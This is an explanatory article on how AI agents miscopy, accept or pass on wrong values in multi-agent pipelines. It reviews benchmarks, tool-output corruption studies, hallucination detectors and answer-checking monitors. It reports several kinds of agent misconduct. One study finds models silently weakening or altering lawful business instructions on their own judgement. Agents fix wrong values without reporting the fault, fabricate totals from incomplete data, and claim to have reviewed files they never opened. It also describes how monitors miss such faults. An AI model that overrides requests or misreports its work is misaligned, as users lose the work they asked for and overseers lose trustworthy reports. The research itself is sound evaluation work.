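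Laban and colleagues say that their harness was basic and that a better one might improve the results. In a later statement, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with checks, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of such systems in the statement, and it sells AI assistants for office documents.

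Agents use code to avoid retyping text when the task allows it. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), an agent had to match passages of classical texts with their English translations. In 445 of 452 sessions, it used code to cut the English fragments out of the supplied text instead of retyping them. The matches were only about half a point better than those from a single model call, a difference that could be due to chance.

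### Similarity scores and model judges

Writing a scoring program for each of 52 domains is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general method would have been good enough. They compared their own scores for 9,851 results from the main experiment with those of several standard methods. Some compare characters or sequences of words, while others compare lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The team also asked GPT 5.4 to rate how equivalent the two versions were, from 0 to 100.

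GPT 5.4's ratings came closest to the team's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.634. But many of the results were easy to score because half the file was missing. Among the roughly 4,600 results whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation fell to 0.474, so GPT 5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the team's scores. Simple text comparisons reached about 0.40.

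Text comparisons gave lower scores for harmless changes, such as a different layout, and they can also miss serious ones. In a ledger of 10,000 characters, changing 96.50 to 69.50 leaves 99.98% of the characters the same. The model judges and the comparisons of meaning tended to give high scores to files that looked right but contained important errors. *WordEval* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, is likewise designed to detect failures that comparisons of visible text or screenshots miss.

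The team compared the judge's ratings with scores from its own programs, not with assessments by accountants or cooks. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in those programs or from choices such as the 20% weight for recipe tips, although the team did test that removing part of a file lowered the score at least in proportion. The judge gave one rating for each whole document, and a model that has to check one amount at a time might do better.

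### From edited files to relayed records

DELEGATE-52 resembles a pipeline that passes on tool output in several ways. The files include ledgers and other lists of records. Without tools, the model has to re-emit every entry, including those the edit shouldn't affect. Each session starts from the previous session's output. A structured format doesn't guarantee good results. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, the domains that Laban and colleagues group as structured records averaged 91.5%, compared with 95.6% for code and configuration files.

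But the models had to transform the files, and that creates errors that a plain relay would not. When a model converts a ledger into euros and back, it can round an amount or use the wrong rate even if it copies every digit correctly. The benchmark has no control condition in which the model returns the file unchanged, so we don't know how much of the 25% loss came from copying. Zeng's results suggest that copying may have caused only a small part of it, although those briefings were far shorter.

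The figures therefore indicate the risk reasonably well for an agent that regroups records or converts them into another format, but they are a poor estimate for one that only forwards them. The wholesaler's second agent, which added a note to an order, falls between these two cases. Most pipelines also have far fewer than 20 stages, so the scores after one or two round trips are usually more relevant.

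There is no human baseline either. A person who had to retype a 4,000-token ledger 20 times would make mistakes too, though an accountant would normally use a spreadsheet to move the entries.

Danjou argues in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation* that programmers solved this problem for human workers long ago with automated checks, and that the same checks should apply to models. For the small ledger, a program could count the entries and add up the amounts before and after the split. That would catch the missing domain renewal and the wrong train fare, but not the sticker printing entry in the software file.

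Another approach is to restrict what a model may change, as *RevGuard* (2026) does for document editing. This protects the rest of the file, but it can't guarantee that a permitted change is correct. For example, converting a ledger into euros requires permission to change every amount, so the restriction wouldn't prevent the model from entering a wrong one.

The April 2026 scores appear to be the latest for DELEGATE-52, but they are out of date as a guide to the best models. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 in 16 months. Newer models such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 would probably lose less than the 19% that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost.

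More capable models may still change content on purpose, which more accurate copying would not prevent. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often the models weakened or altered the request without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, the model acknowledged substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases.

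## Whether the next agent notices a wrong value

A wrong value usually causes harm when a later agent acts on it, as when the wholesaler's booking agent reserved a van for 2 March instead of 3 February. A careful human clerk might have made the same mistake, because the date looked plausible and the clerk would have had no database response to check it against.

Bayes' rule shows why reading the message more carefully wouldn't have helped. If $m$ is the message, the odds that its date is wrong are

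$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid m)}{P(\text{right} \mid m)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(m \mid \text{wrong})}{P(m \mid \text{right})}.$$

The first factor on the right depends on how common wrong dates are. The second is how likely this message would be if the date were wrong, divided by how likely it would be if the date were right. Suppose one date in 1,000 arrives wrong. If wrong dates look just like right ones, the second factor is about 1, so reading the message leaves the odds at 1 to 999. An agent that rejected such dates would be mistaken 999 times in 1,000.

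To catch a wrong date more reliably, the agent needs something to check it against, such as the weekday or the original record. General knowledge can help with public facts, but it doesn't include the date a particular customer wants a delivery. The agents in Zeng's relays had none of these aids, and a planted wrong name was usually still there in the last message.

### Altered tool output as a stand-in for a bad relay

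Few experiments give an agent a record that another agent has miscopied. Most change a tool's output before the agent reads it, so they test how agents handle wrong data from a tool.

An agent that reads "2 March" sees the same text whether the database or another agent got the date wrong, so the source of an error probably has little effect on whether the agent notices it. The type of error may matter more. Experimenters pick wrong values that would change the outcome, such as a different product category, and these may be easier to spot than two swapped digits. If so, the noticing rates below are too high for miscopied records.

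Recovery rates transfer less well, because in most of these experiments the agent can call the tool again or open the source data and find the right value. The booking agent has no access to the order database, so it couldn't do this even if it suspected the date was wrong. The recovery rates are too high for an agent that can't check the source.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results agents got from analysing small tables but left the tables intact. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts from runs in which an agent had answered a multi-step question correctly. The experimenters replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools.

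| Study | Tasks | Models | Altered output | Noticing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RITE* | 167 cases from nine shopping workflows | 10 | A wrong category, product, number or similar value | 20.8–33.6% | 27.7–40.3% of tasks solved, against 71.6–82.7% with the right value |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | 24 tasks, such as trading and travel booking | 6 | A changed number, list or field | 58.8% | 60.4% reached the same end state as a normal run, against 63.3% for two normal runs |
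| Tao and Yin | 58 questions about small tables | 3 | A wrong total, label or column meaning, among others | 17–67% checked the data, depending on the error | 17–65%, depending on the error |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | Multi-step questions, 3,175 altered runs | 3 | Six kinds of missing, irrelevant or wrong evidence | About 33% answered correctly and acknowledged the error | 87.5% answered correctly |

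In 20 of the 167 cases in *RITE*, the wrong value is in the input to a later tool rather than in a tool's output. These cases are more like an agent's own copying errors, but the results above combine them with the other 147.

### Errors without an error message

The noticing rates differ partly because the studies count different things. *RITE* required an agent to identify a problem and act on it, such as by calling a tool again, while *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* only required it to treat the result as a problem in what it wrote next. Agents also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of the normal runs in which the call had succeeded, so the altered values raised the rate by 32 percentage points, which is close to the best noticing rate in *RITE*. Some of the alterations were also easy to catch, since changing a number by 20 to 60% can produce a fuel level higher than the tank's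 capacity.

Agents responded far more reliably to error messages, which a miscopied record does not produce. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, they treated 91.3% of explicit failures as problems, with almost identical rates for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. In *RITE*, explicit failures raised the noticing rate to between 46.8% and 59.4%.

Whether an agent notices a wrong value also depends on the type of error. Agents in *RITE* noticed 34.2% of numbers shifted into a neighbouring range, but only 9.9% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. In one case, the experimenters changed the category of an article a user had read from "Finance/Stocks" to "Pet/Cat". The agent had to decide whether the user's main interest was finance or pets. The request mentioned news about CATL, a battery manufacturer, which pointed to finance. Further tool calls returned summaries of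 comedy and daily-life videos. The agent treated the absence of finance videos as evidence that the user was interested in pets, and recommended cat food and litter boxes.

Extra reasoning did not help agents notice more faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compares three models that reason before answering with versions from the same families that don't. The reasoning models noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower, although they changed their next action more often. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule. For one pair, the experimenters also added an instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected. The models noticed 60.6% of altered values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

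### Noticing an error without repairing it

An agent that suspects a value still has to find the right one and use it. In *RITE*, agents called the original tool again in only 147 of the 1,575 runs with a wrong value. The call never returned the planted value. It returned the right value in 87 of those runs and something else in the other 60. Among agents that noticed a problem, 65.5% solved the task if they called the tool again, compared with 38.7% if they didn't.

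Even when a second call returned the correct value, the agent sometimes didn't use it. One agent had to find the last viewer comment in the opening part of a live stream, and the experimenters had shifted the time interval by 140 seconds. The agent got an unrelated error because its request lacked the stream's identifier, and it retrieved the correct interval while fixing that error. But it never used the interval to choose the comment. The tools didn't show where the opening part ended, so the agent assumed it lasted ten minutes and chose the wrong comment.

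*RITE* then added a step in which the agent had to consider whether to trust or verify each tool result before using it. All three models tested noticed more errors and called the original tool more often. For GLM-5.2, the share of runs with such a call more than tripled. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no more tasks than before.

The success rates in *RITE* are probably too low. In a sample of 100 answers, the scoring model accepted 69, while a majority of human annotators accepted 89. But the same model scored runs with right values and runs with wrong ones, so its strictness is unlikely to explain why success roughly halved when values were wrong.

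*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* gives weaker evidence on whether noticing helps. Agents reached the normal end state in 55.6% of runs where they noticed a fault and 55.7% of runs where they didn't. But this comparison mixes different types of fault, and the altered values were both hard to notice and fairly harmless to the end state. Within each type, noticing was associated with better recovery, though the association weakened when the analysis also controlled for differences between models. The end state excludes what the agent told the user, so an agent could quote a wrong price and still count as recovered.

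Access to the right data seems to matter more than the instruction to check. Tao and Yin gave 118 questions to a GPT model in three agent frameworks, and altered output lowered the share of correct answers from 92–99% to 59–67%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89% right under the same kind of alteration. This rose to 100% when the model ran a second time on the same question without seeing its first answer, but only to 90% when the second run was given that answer and asked to verify it against the source data.

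The plain second run did so well partly because Tao and Yin altered only the first suitable output. Later calls returned correct data whether or not the agent suspected anything. In a separate experiment, they controlled which data the second run received. With correct data, new attempts were right 48 out of 48 times, and reviews of the first attempt were right 47 out of 48. When all the relevant data was wrong, both scored 0 out of 48.

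In 1,572 other trials, later outputs could also be wrong. In 101 of them, the agent made a further check but still gave the planted answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned altered data. The wholesaler's booking agent would face a similar problem if it asked the second agent to confirm the date, because the second agent might read 2 March from its own earlier message. Querying the database instead would return 3 February.

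A wrong value in a request can be just as persistent. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), the revised version of the AgentProp-Bench study, tested seven models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks. After the model wrote its first tool call, a program replaced one value with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. The tool then returned a correct answer to the altered request. This resembles an agent miscopying a value into a tool call, except that the agent had written the right value and could have compared it with the result.

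Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. The increase was 44.7 points in pairs where all the calls in the changed run were valid. The error rate was high even without the change, partly because Gurram's harness didn't tell the models what inputs the tools required. The study doesn't report how often agents noticed the wrong city, but an agent that did could have repeated the call with the right one.

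Gurram scored these runs with a program that recalculated the correct tool results. A panel of three language models scored the same pairs and missed most of the damage, finding an increase of only 2.5 points, because it compared the answers with task descriptions that didn't contain the correct values.

### Right answers that leave the fault unreported

Agents can also recover from a wrong value without reporting it. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents reached the right answer in 87.5% of the scored altered runs, including 54.8% in which they did not acknowledge that the earlier evidence was wrong. These unacknowledged recoveries made up nearly two thirds of the total. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed fluent false statements.

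The high recovery rate is partly due to the experiment's design. The experiment used only questions the agent had already answered correctly once, and all the later tool calls returned uncorrupted results. The questions, from the HotpotQA dataset, concern public facts that a model may remember from training. Recovery varied by model, from 71–78% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94–98% for GPT-4.1.

Correcting a wrong value without reporting it may be good enough when an agent is answering a single question, but in a pipeline it leaves the fault in place. Suppose the booking agent worked out the right delivery date and used it without comment. An invoicing agent that received the same message could still use the wrong date, 2 March, and the operator would have no reason to look for the cause. A test that scored only the booking would count the run as a success.

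Agents also pass on values they have questioned. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of web searches and of a tool that runs code. When agents used an altered result in the final answer, they warned the user only 4.2% of the time. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave many of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In arithmetic runs that ended with the altered number, the models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 87.9% and 96.0% of the time, and stated the correct number 73.0% and 64.2% of the time. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed almost all of this.

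### A sub-agent's summary with a false claim

The same study contains the experiment closest to a real relay. A main agent had to summarise three named documents and could ask a sub-agent to read each one. The sub-agent returned five sentences but not the document, so the main agent had to rely on an account of a source it couldn't see. The 45 documents were 19th-century novels and research papers, some too recent for any of the models to have seen in training.

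The researchers prepared the sub-agent's summaries in advance. In one version, they replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, in the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind most language models, they wrote that the design used convolution instead of attention. In another version, they kept the original claims and added a false one.

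Across 14 models, the main agent repeated the replacement claim in an average of 40.1% of cases, from 22.5% for Gemma 4 31B to 61.4% for Gemma 4 12B. It repeated the added claim in 27.3% of cases. When models had given the correct information without the sub-agent, they still repeated a false replacement in 26.8% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to reject it.

The agent did not necessarily notice the replacement in the other 59.9% of cases. It was condensing three summaries into one answer and may have left the claim out to save space. A further test used QuALITY, a set of questions about long documents, and made omission harder because the answer depended on the altered claim. The main agent adopted the false claim in 94.7% of cases in that test. This is the better estimate for a pipeline in which the next stage needs a particular value, as the booking agent needs the date.

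Models repeated more false claims about recent papers than about older ones, as expected if background knowledge helps them avoid repeating errors. An internal order record is even less familiar than a recent paper, so models are likely to repeat a wrong date in one even more often. However, the test used false statements written by the researchers, not copying errors made by a sub-agent.

Six of the models also received the same summaries in other ways. They adopted the false claim in 39.0% of cases when it came from the sub-agent, 36.7% when the user supplied it and 37.4% when it appeared under a heading for background material. The apparent source therefore made little difference for summaries, which supports applying results from altered tool output to messages from agents. The source mattered much more for arithmetic, where the models accepted 40.2% of wrong results from the code tool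 but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. A model can check arithmetic by redoing the calculation, which isn't possible for a value such as an order number.

Telling the models to compare the summaries with their own knowledge reduced the adoption of false claims from 39.0% to 29.3%, but accuracy with correct summaries also fell, from 68.1% to 63.7%. Telling them to verify conflicting information with further tool calls lowered adoption to 35.2% without reducing accuracy. Asking them to disclose conflicts had almost no effect on adoption (38.0%).

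### Warnings and the option to give no answer

If agents seldom notice errors by themselves, a program could warn them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes how agents respond to such warnings. The agents had to report how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions, but the catalogue service sometimes ignored a condition or applied it wrongly and returned a plausible but wrong count.

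The harness detected this with extra queries. Suppose a catalogue contains 50 open orders. The counts of open orders from Leeds and from elsewhere should add up to 50. If the service ignores the location in both queries, it returns 50 each time, and the total of 100 shows that something is wrong. In the warning conditions, the harness then notified the agent that the result had failed a check.

The table shows how often agents reported a wrong count when the service was faulty. The first results column gives the average for seven open models, and the other three columns give results for individual OpenAI models.

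| What the harness did | Open models (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-5.6 Terra (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warned the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withheld the suspect count | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

With the warning, the open models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 in normal runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they still gave a number. A short addition to the instructions that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without evidence of a fault, a similar instruction had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

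The effect varied widely between models. The best open model gave no wrong answers, while the worst gave them in 59% of runs. The option also made models more cautious without helping them recover the correct count. The open models gave no count in 76.8% of the faulty runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% with no warning to 5.0%. When the service worked properly, the option and the warning together lowered the open models' accuracy only slightly, from 84.9% to 83.5%. The three OpenAI models lost more, falling from 92.1% to 78.7% on average.

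Asking a model "how many" seems to push it towards giving a number, even one it doubts. Pipeline schemas can do the same. If the delivery date is a required field that accepts only dates, an agent that doubts the date has no valid way to leave it blank. Allowing an empty value, with a separate field for the reason, would let it do so. The later stage would also have to stop when it received an empty date.

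Withholding the count worked better because the agent no longer had to decide whether to trust it. For a relay error, the harness may be able to supply the correct value instead of just withholding the wrong one, since it may still have the original tool output.

### When the original history has been cleared

Agents on long tasks can also lose access to the original data within a single run. The conversation grows with every tool result, so some systems clear it and keep only notes. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, built an agent that keeps a list of established facts and a plan. It can decide to clear the rest of its history and continue with only its instructions, the original question and those notes, which are then effectively a message from the agent to itself.

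To see how the agent handled bad notes, the researchers altered entries by hand in runs that had otherwise succeeded. When they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent had no search results to compare it with and followed the new plan without objection. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent recorded it, the agent often noticed, because the search results that established the fact were still in the conversation.

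When the agent had cleared its history after recording the fact, it never recovered from the change. This pattern comes from individual cases, and the researchers give no rates. Zhu and colleagues describe such errors as undetectable in principle, which slightly overstates the problem, because the agent still had its search tools and could have looked the fact up again. But it had no reason, based on its notes, to doubt that particular fact, and repeating every search would defeat the purpose of keeping notes.

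They suggest that each recorded fact should carry a pointer to the evidence behind it, so that the agent can retrieve it again after clearing its history. The wholesaler's second agent could similarly send a reference to the database record along with the date. This would help only if the booking agent had permission to read the record and opened it before booking the van.

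## Using a second model to compare answers with tool output

An agent that receives a wrong date usually has nothing to check it against, but the harness often has the original tool output, which it received before any model restated it. The harness can give both versions to a second model and ask whether they agree. If the relayed data is still a record with the same fields, ordinary code can compare them with less compute. Many agents answer in prose, though. They may write 2027-02-03 as "the first Wednesday in February", or leave out twelve of fifteen fields, which may be just what the user wanted. Code can't easily judge whether such an answer agrees with the tool output, but a language model might be able to.

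### Five labels, one edit per example

Ivanov and colleagues built ToolHACE to test how well models compare answers with tool output. They started from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 dialogues in which an assistant calls tools. Each ToolHACE example contains a question, a tool call, the tool output, an answer and one of five labels.

| Label | What the answer does | Main way of producing examples | Test examples |
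|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees with the tool output and covers the question | Keeping the original answer | 5,252 |
| Answer Mismatch | Contradicts a value in the tool output | Changing values in the tool output | 1,196 |
| Overgeneration | Adds content the tool output doesn't support | Deleting fields from the tool output, or adding sentences to the answer | 2,316 |
| Undergeneration | Leaves out something the question required | Writing an answer without it | 1,321 |
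| Missing Tool | Offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform | Adding such a sentence to the answer | 1,521 |

To produce a contradiction, the team changed the tool output and left the answer alone. In one example, a tool returned analysts' ratings of several companies' shares, and the answer gave Apple 30 "buy" and 10 "hold" ratings. A program replaced the Apple figures in the tool output with 17 and 3 but didn't change Tesla's, so the answer became wrong about Apple and stayed right about Tesla. In other examples, the changes are scattered over the whole record. The program took its replacement values from other calls with the same structure, which kept the data types valid. For part of the dataset, a language model made the edits, with instructions to change one to three values subtly.

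In real miscopying, the tool output is right and the answer is wrong. Editing the tool output reverses this, but that should make little difference to a detector that only compares the two texts. Editing the tool output also has the advantage that the resulting wrong answer reads just like a right one, so a detector can't recognise it by its style and has to compare the values.

### A colour conversion that no longer matches

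In another example, the task is to convert a colour from CMYK, the four-ink system printers use, to RGB, the red, green and blue values for a screen. The tool originally returned 184, 147 and 115, and the answer repeated those numbers. After the edit, the two texts read as follows.

```
tool output:  {"R": 95, "G": 72, "B": 54}
answer:       The CMYK code converts to RGB: R=184, G=147, B=115.
```

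The correct label is Answer Mismatch, and the detector should mark 184, 147 and 115 as the contradicting passages, even if it can convert colours itself. The request specified 20% cyan and 10% black, and the usual formula for red gives 255 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 184. The answer's red value is therefore right and the edited tool output is wrong, but the detector's task is only to find where the two differ.

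The scoring is strict about where a marked passage begins and ends. The number of characters shared by the detector's passage and the correct one, divided by the total number the two cover, must reach about 0.75. If the detector marks "R=184" instead of "184", the passages share three of five characters, which gives 0.6, so the detector gets no credit for finding the error and a penalty for a false alarm. Exact boundaries would hardly matter if a harness only used the detector to decide whether to stop an answer.

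### Natural errors and two giveaways

Edited examples may differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so the team also collected natural mistakes. Four small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families read 2,500 dialogues up to the tool output and wrote their own answers, 9,163 of which were usable. Two other models judged each answer. GPT-4o then reviewed every answer both had flagged and 15% of those on which they disagreed.

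The team reports 2,155 faulty answers, of which 14.2% contradicted the tool output and 32.7% left out something the question required. If all 2,155 came from the small models' 9,163 answers, about 3% of those models' answers contradicted the tool output. But the judges were given at most 2,500 characters of tool output, so an answer that correctly used a later part of a long result could have looked unsupported.

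Ivanov and colleagues found a fairly similar mix of error types in the edited and natural examples, and concluded that the edited ones are a good substitute for natural ones. This is weak evidence, because two sets with the same mix of types can still contain very different mistakes. For example, writing 95 for 184 is probably easier to catch than swapping two digits. The judges of natural errors also used a broader definition of Missing Tool that covered any unsupported fact, so the shares of each error type aren't strictly comparable. Ivanov and colleagues don't give separate detector scores for the natural errors.

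The team searched more thoroughly for accidental clues. In an early version, 99% of the Missing Tool examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have recognised them from those words alone. The team reworded these endings, added similar offers to correct answers, and gave those dialogues tools that could carry out the offers.

Length was another clue to whether an answer was correct, since answers with added content were longer than correct ones and answers with omissions were shorter. To remove this clue, a model created a correct version of such examples by keeping the answer word for word and changing its context. If the answer made unsupported claims, the model added the supporting data to the tool output. If the answer was incomplete, the model cut down the tool output and the question until nothing was missing.

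The team also removed every training example whose source dialogue appeared in the test set. Before these changes, it had three models check the test labels and kept the 90.6% of examples where at least two agreed with the label. In the 500-example sample, human reviewers agreed with 96% of the Answer Mismatch labels.

### Scores of prompted and trained detectors

The simplest detector is a general model with written instructions. Ivanov and colleagues tried GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 in this role. They also trained small models on labelled examples, including Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. The training examples came from several sources:

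- RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents and data, with the unsupported passages marked;
- PsiloQA, a similar set of answers to factual questions;
- HAD, which covers twelve kinds of text generation;
- Glaive, another collection of tool calls, to which the team applied its own editing methods;
- the training part of ToolHACE.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of a detector's alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of errors it finds:

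$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A perfect detector scores 100. In the table, "flagged" scores apply to the answer as a whole, and "marked" scores apply to the exact passage. The marked scores include only answers whose error type the detector identified correctly, so they leave out the errors it missed.

| Detector | Contradictions flagged | Contradictions marked | Unsupported additions marked | Missing tools marked | Omissions flagged |
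|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 55.15 | 50.99 | 68.87 | 77.52 | 57.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 54.69 | 52.77 | 66.82 | 76.94 | 37.79 |
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 55.81 | 56.07 | 73.84 | 73.60 | 58.13 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 70.50 | 22.09 | 54.79 | 55.97 | 12.67 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on PsiloQA | 46.88 | 41.17 | 38.69 | 52.25 | 37.53 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on HAD | 74.46 | 31.25 | 27.89 | 43.74 | 41.18 |
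| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on edited Glaive | 56.56 | 57.24 | 30.60 | 53.92 | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 92.75 | 71.79 | 83.45 | 81.60 | 93.26 |

Contradictions, the error closest to a miscopied value, were the hardest type to mark for every general model and for the best trained model. The general models scored about 55 at flagging them, which is poor. Flagging every answer would score about 31 on the same mix of correct and contradicting answers. A detector could score 55 by, for example, catching 80% of the contradictions but also flagging a quarter of the correct answers.

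The instructions may partly explain the poor results. Under them, the general models had to treat an unrequested offer at the end of an answer as an error, but the team had added such offers, backed by tools, to many correct answers. A model that followed the instructions too literally would have flagged those too. None of the three was among the strongest models available in October 2026, so a current model with better instructions might do considerably better.

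Averaged over the three types of marked passage, Qwen3.5-2B scored 78.95 after training on ToolHACE, compared with 44.28 after training on RAGTruth. For contradictions alone, the score after training on ToolHACE was almost 50 points higher. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that detectors need training on specialised tool data.

The Glaive examples also consist of tool calls, and the team edited them by the same methods, but the detector trained on them averaged only 47.26, barely better than with RAGTruth. Glaive did help with marking contradictions, where the score rose to 57.24. Still, much of ToolHACE's advantage must come from something other than tool data in general, such as familiarity with its labels, style of answer or share of correct examples. Only 14% of the Glaive examples were correct, compared with 45% of the ToolHACE test. A developer who trained a detector on ToolHACE and used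 it on different tools might therefore see a smaller gain.

The ToolHACE-trained model's score for flagging contradictions fell from 92.75 to 29.50 on what appears to be a Russian version of the test. Some of the published figures also need confirmation, because the paper's discussion describes omissions as hard even for the best trained detectors, while its results give a score of 93.26 for detecting them.

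Even a detector that scores 92.75 would raise many false alarms in use. Catching 93% of contradictions and wrongly flagging 1.7% of correct answers would produce roughly that score. If one answer in 100 contained a contradiction, this detector would raise 93 justified alarms and 168 false ones per 10,000 answers. The weaker detector, which catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags a quarter of correct answers, would raise 80 justified alarms and 2,475 false ones. A harness could still use the better detector to trigger a retry, but not to reject answers outright.

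### A monitor that sends answers back

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests a monitor that returns suspect answers to the agent for correction. The agents worked through 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In each run, the test program could make one tool fail in one of nine ways, such as denying access, timing out or returning only some of the rows. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 together completed 2,100 runs.

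Kaynar and colleagues classed each run as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication. They use "fabrication" for any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, including a total it added up correctly from incomplete data. Most of the study therefore concerns bad data from tools rather than agents misreporting what tools returned. The monitor's checks would apply to either problem.

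The monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews the log after every step and can send the agent advice, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, it applies up to four checks.

- If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a different result.
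- For other answers, code picks out the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result.
- For the remaining answers, Sonnet 4.6 checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

The agent may revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection needn't ruin a correct run.

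Code therefore does most of the comparing, even though the monitor is a language model. An early version asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Like the model judges that rated edited documents, it had to assess correctness without a reliable way to establish it. Models did much better when they were given the right answer. When Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 graded a sample of runs against the correct results, they agreed on 94%.

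| Version | Correct runs (%) | Honest failures (%) | Fabrications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6 | 37.1 | 17.3 |
| Full monitor | 56.3 | 33.0 | 10.8 |
| Monitor without the model's final check | 54.7 | 31.9 | 13.4 |

The share of correct runs rose most for the two Llama models, from 19% to 39% for the smaller and from 33% to 55% for the larger. DeepSeek-V4 improved from 68% to 74%. Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct runs also fell, by 5.7 points. Some correct answers were rejected because the recalculation was based on a misreading of tasks that needed a further step, such as converting a total into another unit.

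The monitor made 6.4 model calls per run on average, while the agent took about 11 steps. Each monitor call goes to a stronger model, so the monitor could well cost as much as the agent. Nearly all of the monitor's cost comes from reviewing the steps, since the final checks need at most one call.

It's unclear whether the expensive part is worth the cost. The version in the last row, as Kaynar and colleagues describe it, drops only the check for a changed question and keeps the advice during the run. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from comparing answers with tool output and how much came from telling weak agents when to retry. Testing a version with only the final code checks would answer this and cost almost nothing.

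The rule for matching values is also too loose to catch most silent corruption. It rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in any tool output. The wholesaler's altered order still had the right order number and amount, so it would probably pass despite the wrong date. An answer that gave only the wrong date, 2 March, could also pass if another order in the tool output was due that day. The rule suits invented results, where every value tends to be wrong, but checking a relayed record requires comparing each field with the same field in the original.

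### When the tool output is itself incomplete

Results were worst when a tool returned only part of the data and reported success. In one run, the agent added up half the rows and gave "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Without the monitor, 38.3% of runs with this fault ended in a fabricated answer. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models overall, fabricated an answer in 27.2% of its runs with this fault.

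The monitor lowered the rate only to 32.1%, and without the model's final check the rate was 40.7%. One reason is that the monitor starts after an error appears, and a shortened result contains no error. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Even a monitor that reviewed every run could not detect the fault by comparing the answer with the tool output, because recalculating the total from the rows the agent received also gives $32,000.

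Telling agents never to state a value they hadn't got from a tool reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but not for incomplete data, where it was 40%. In those cases the agents had got their numbers from a tool, so they were following the instruction. When agents didn't reason before each action, fabrication on incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%, probably because reasoning had helped some of them notice that a result looked short.

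Detecting the gap reliably requires outside information, which can come from extra queries like those that exposed the faulty catalogue service. A pipeline monitor that compared each agent's message only with the previous agent's would also miss any rows lost earlier, because they would be absent from both messages.

### Reading a model's activations

A detector can also use a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes in each of its layers as it processes text. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) use them to look for what they call completion unfaithfulness, where a final report claims success but the log of the run doesn't support it.

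Such reports are common even from leading models. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 coding agents to review collections of files and compared their reports with their logs. In two thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Comparing text was enough to find these cases, because the log shows which files an agent opened.

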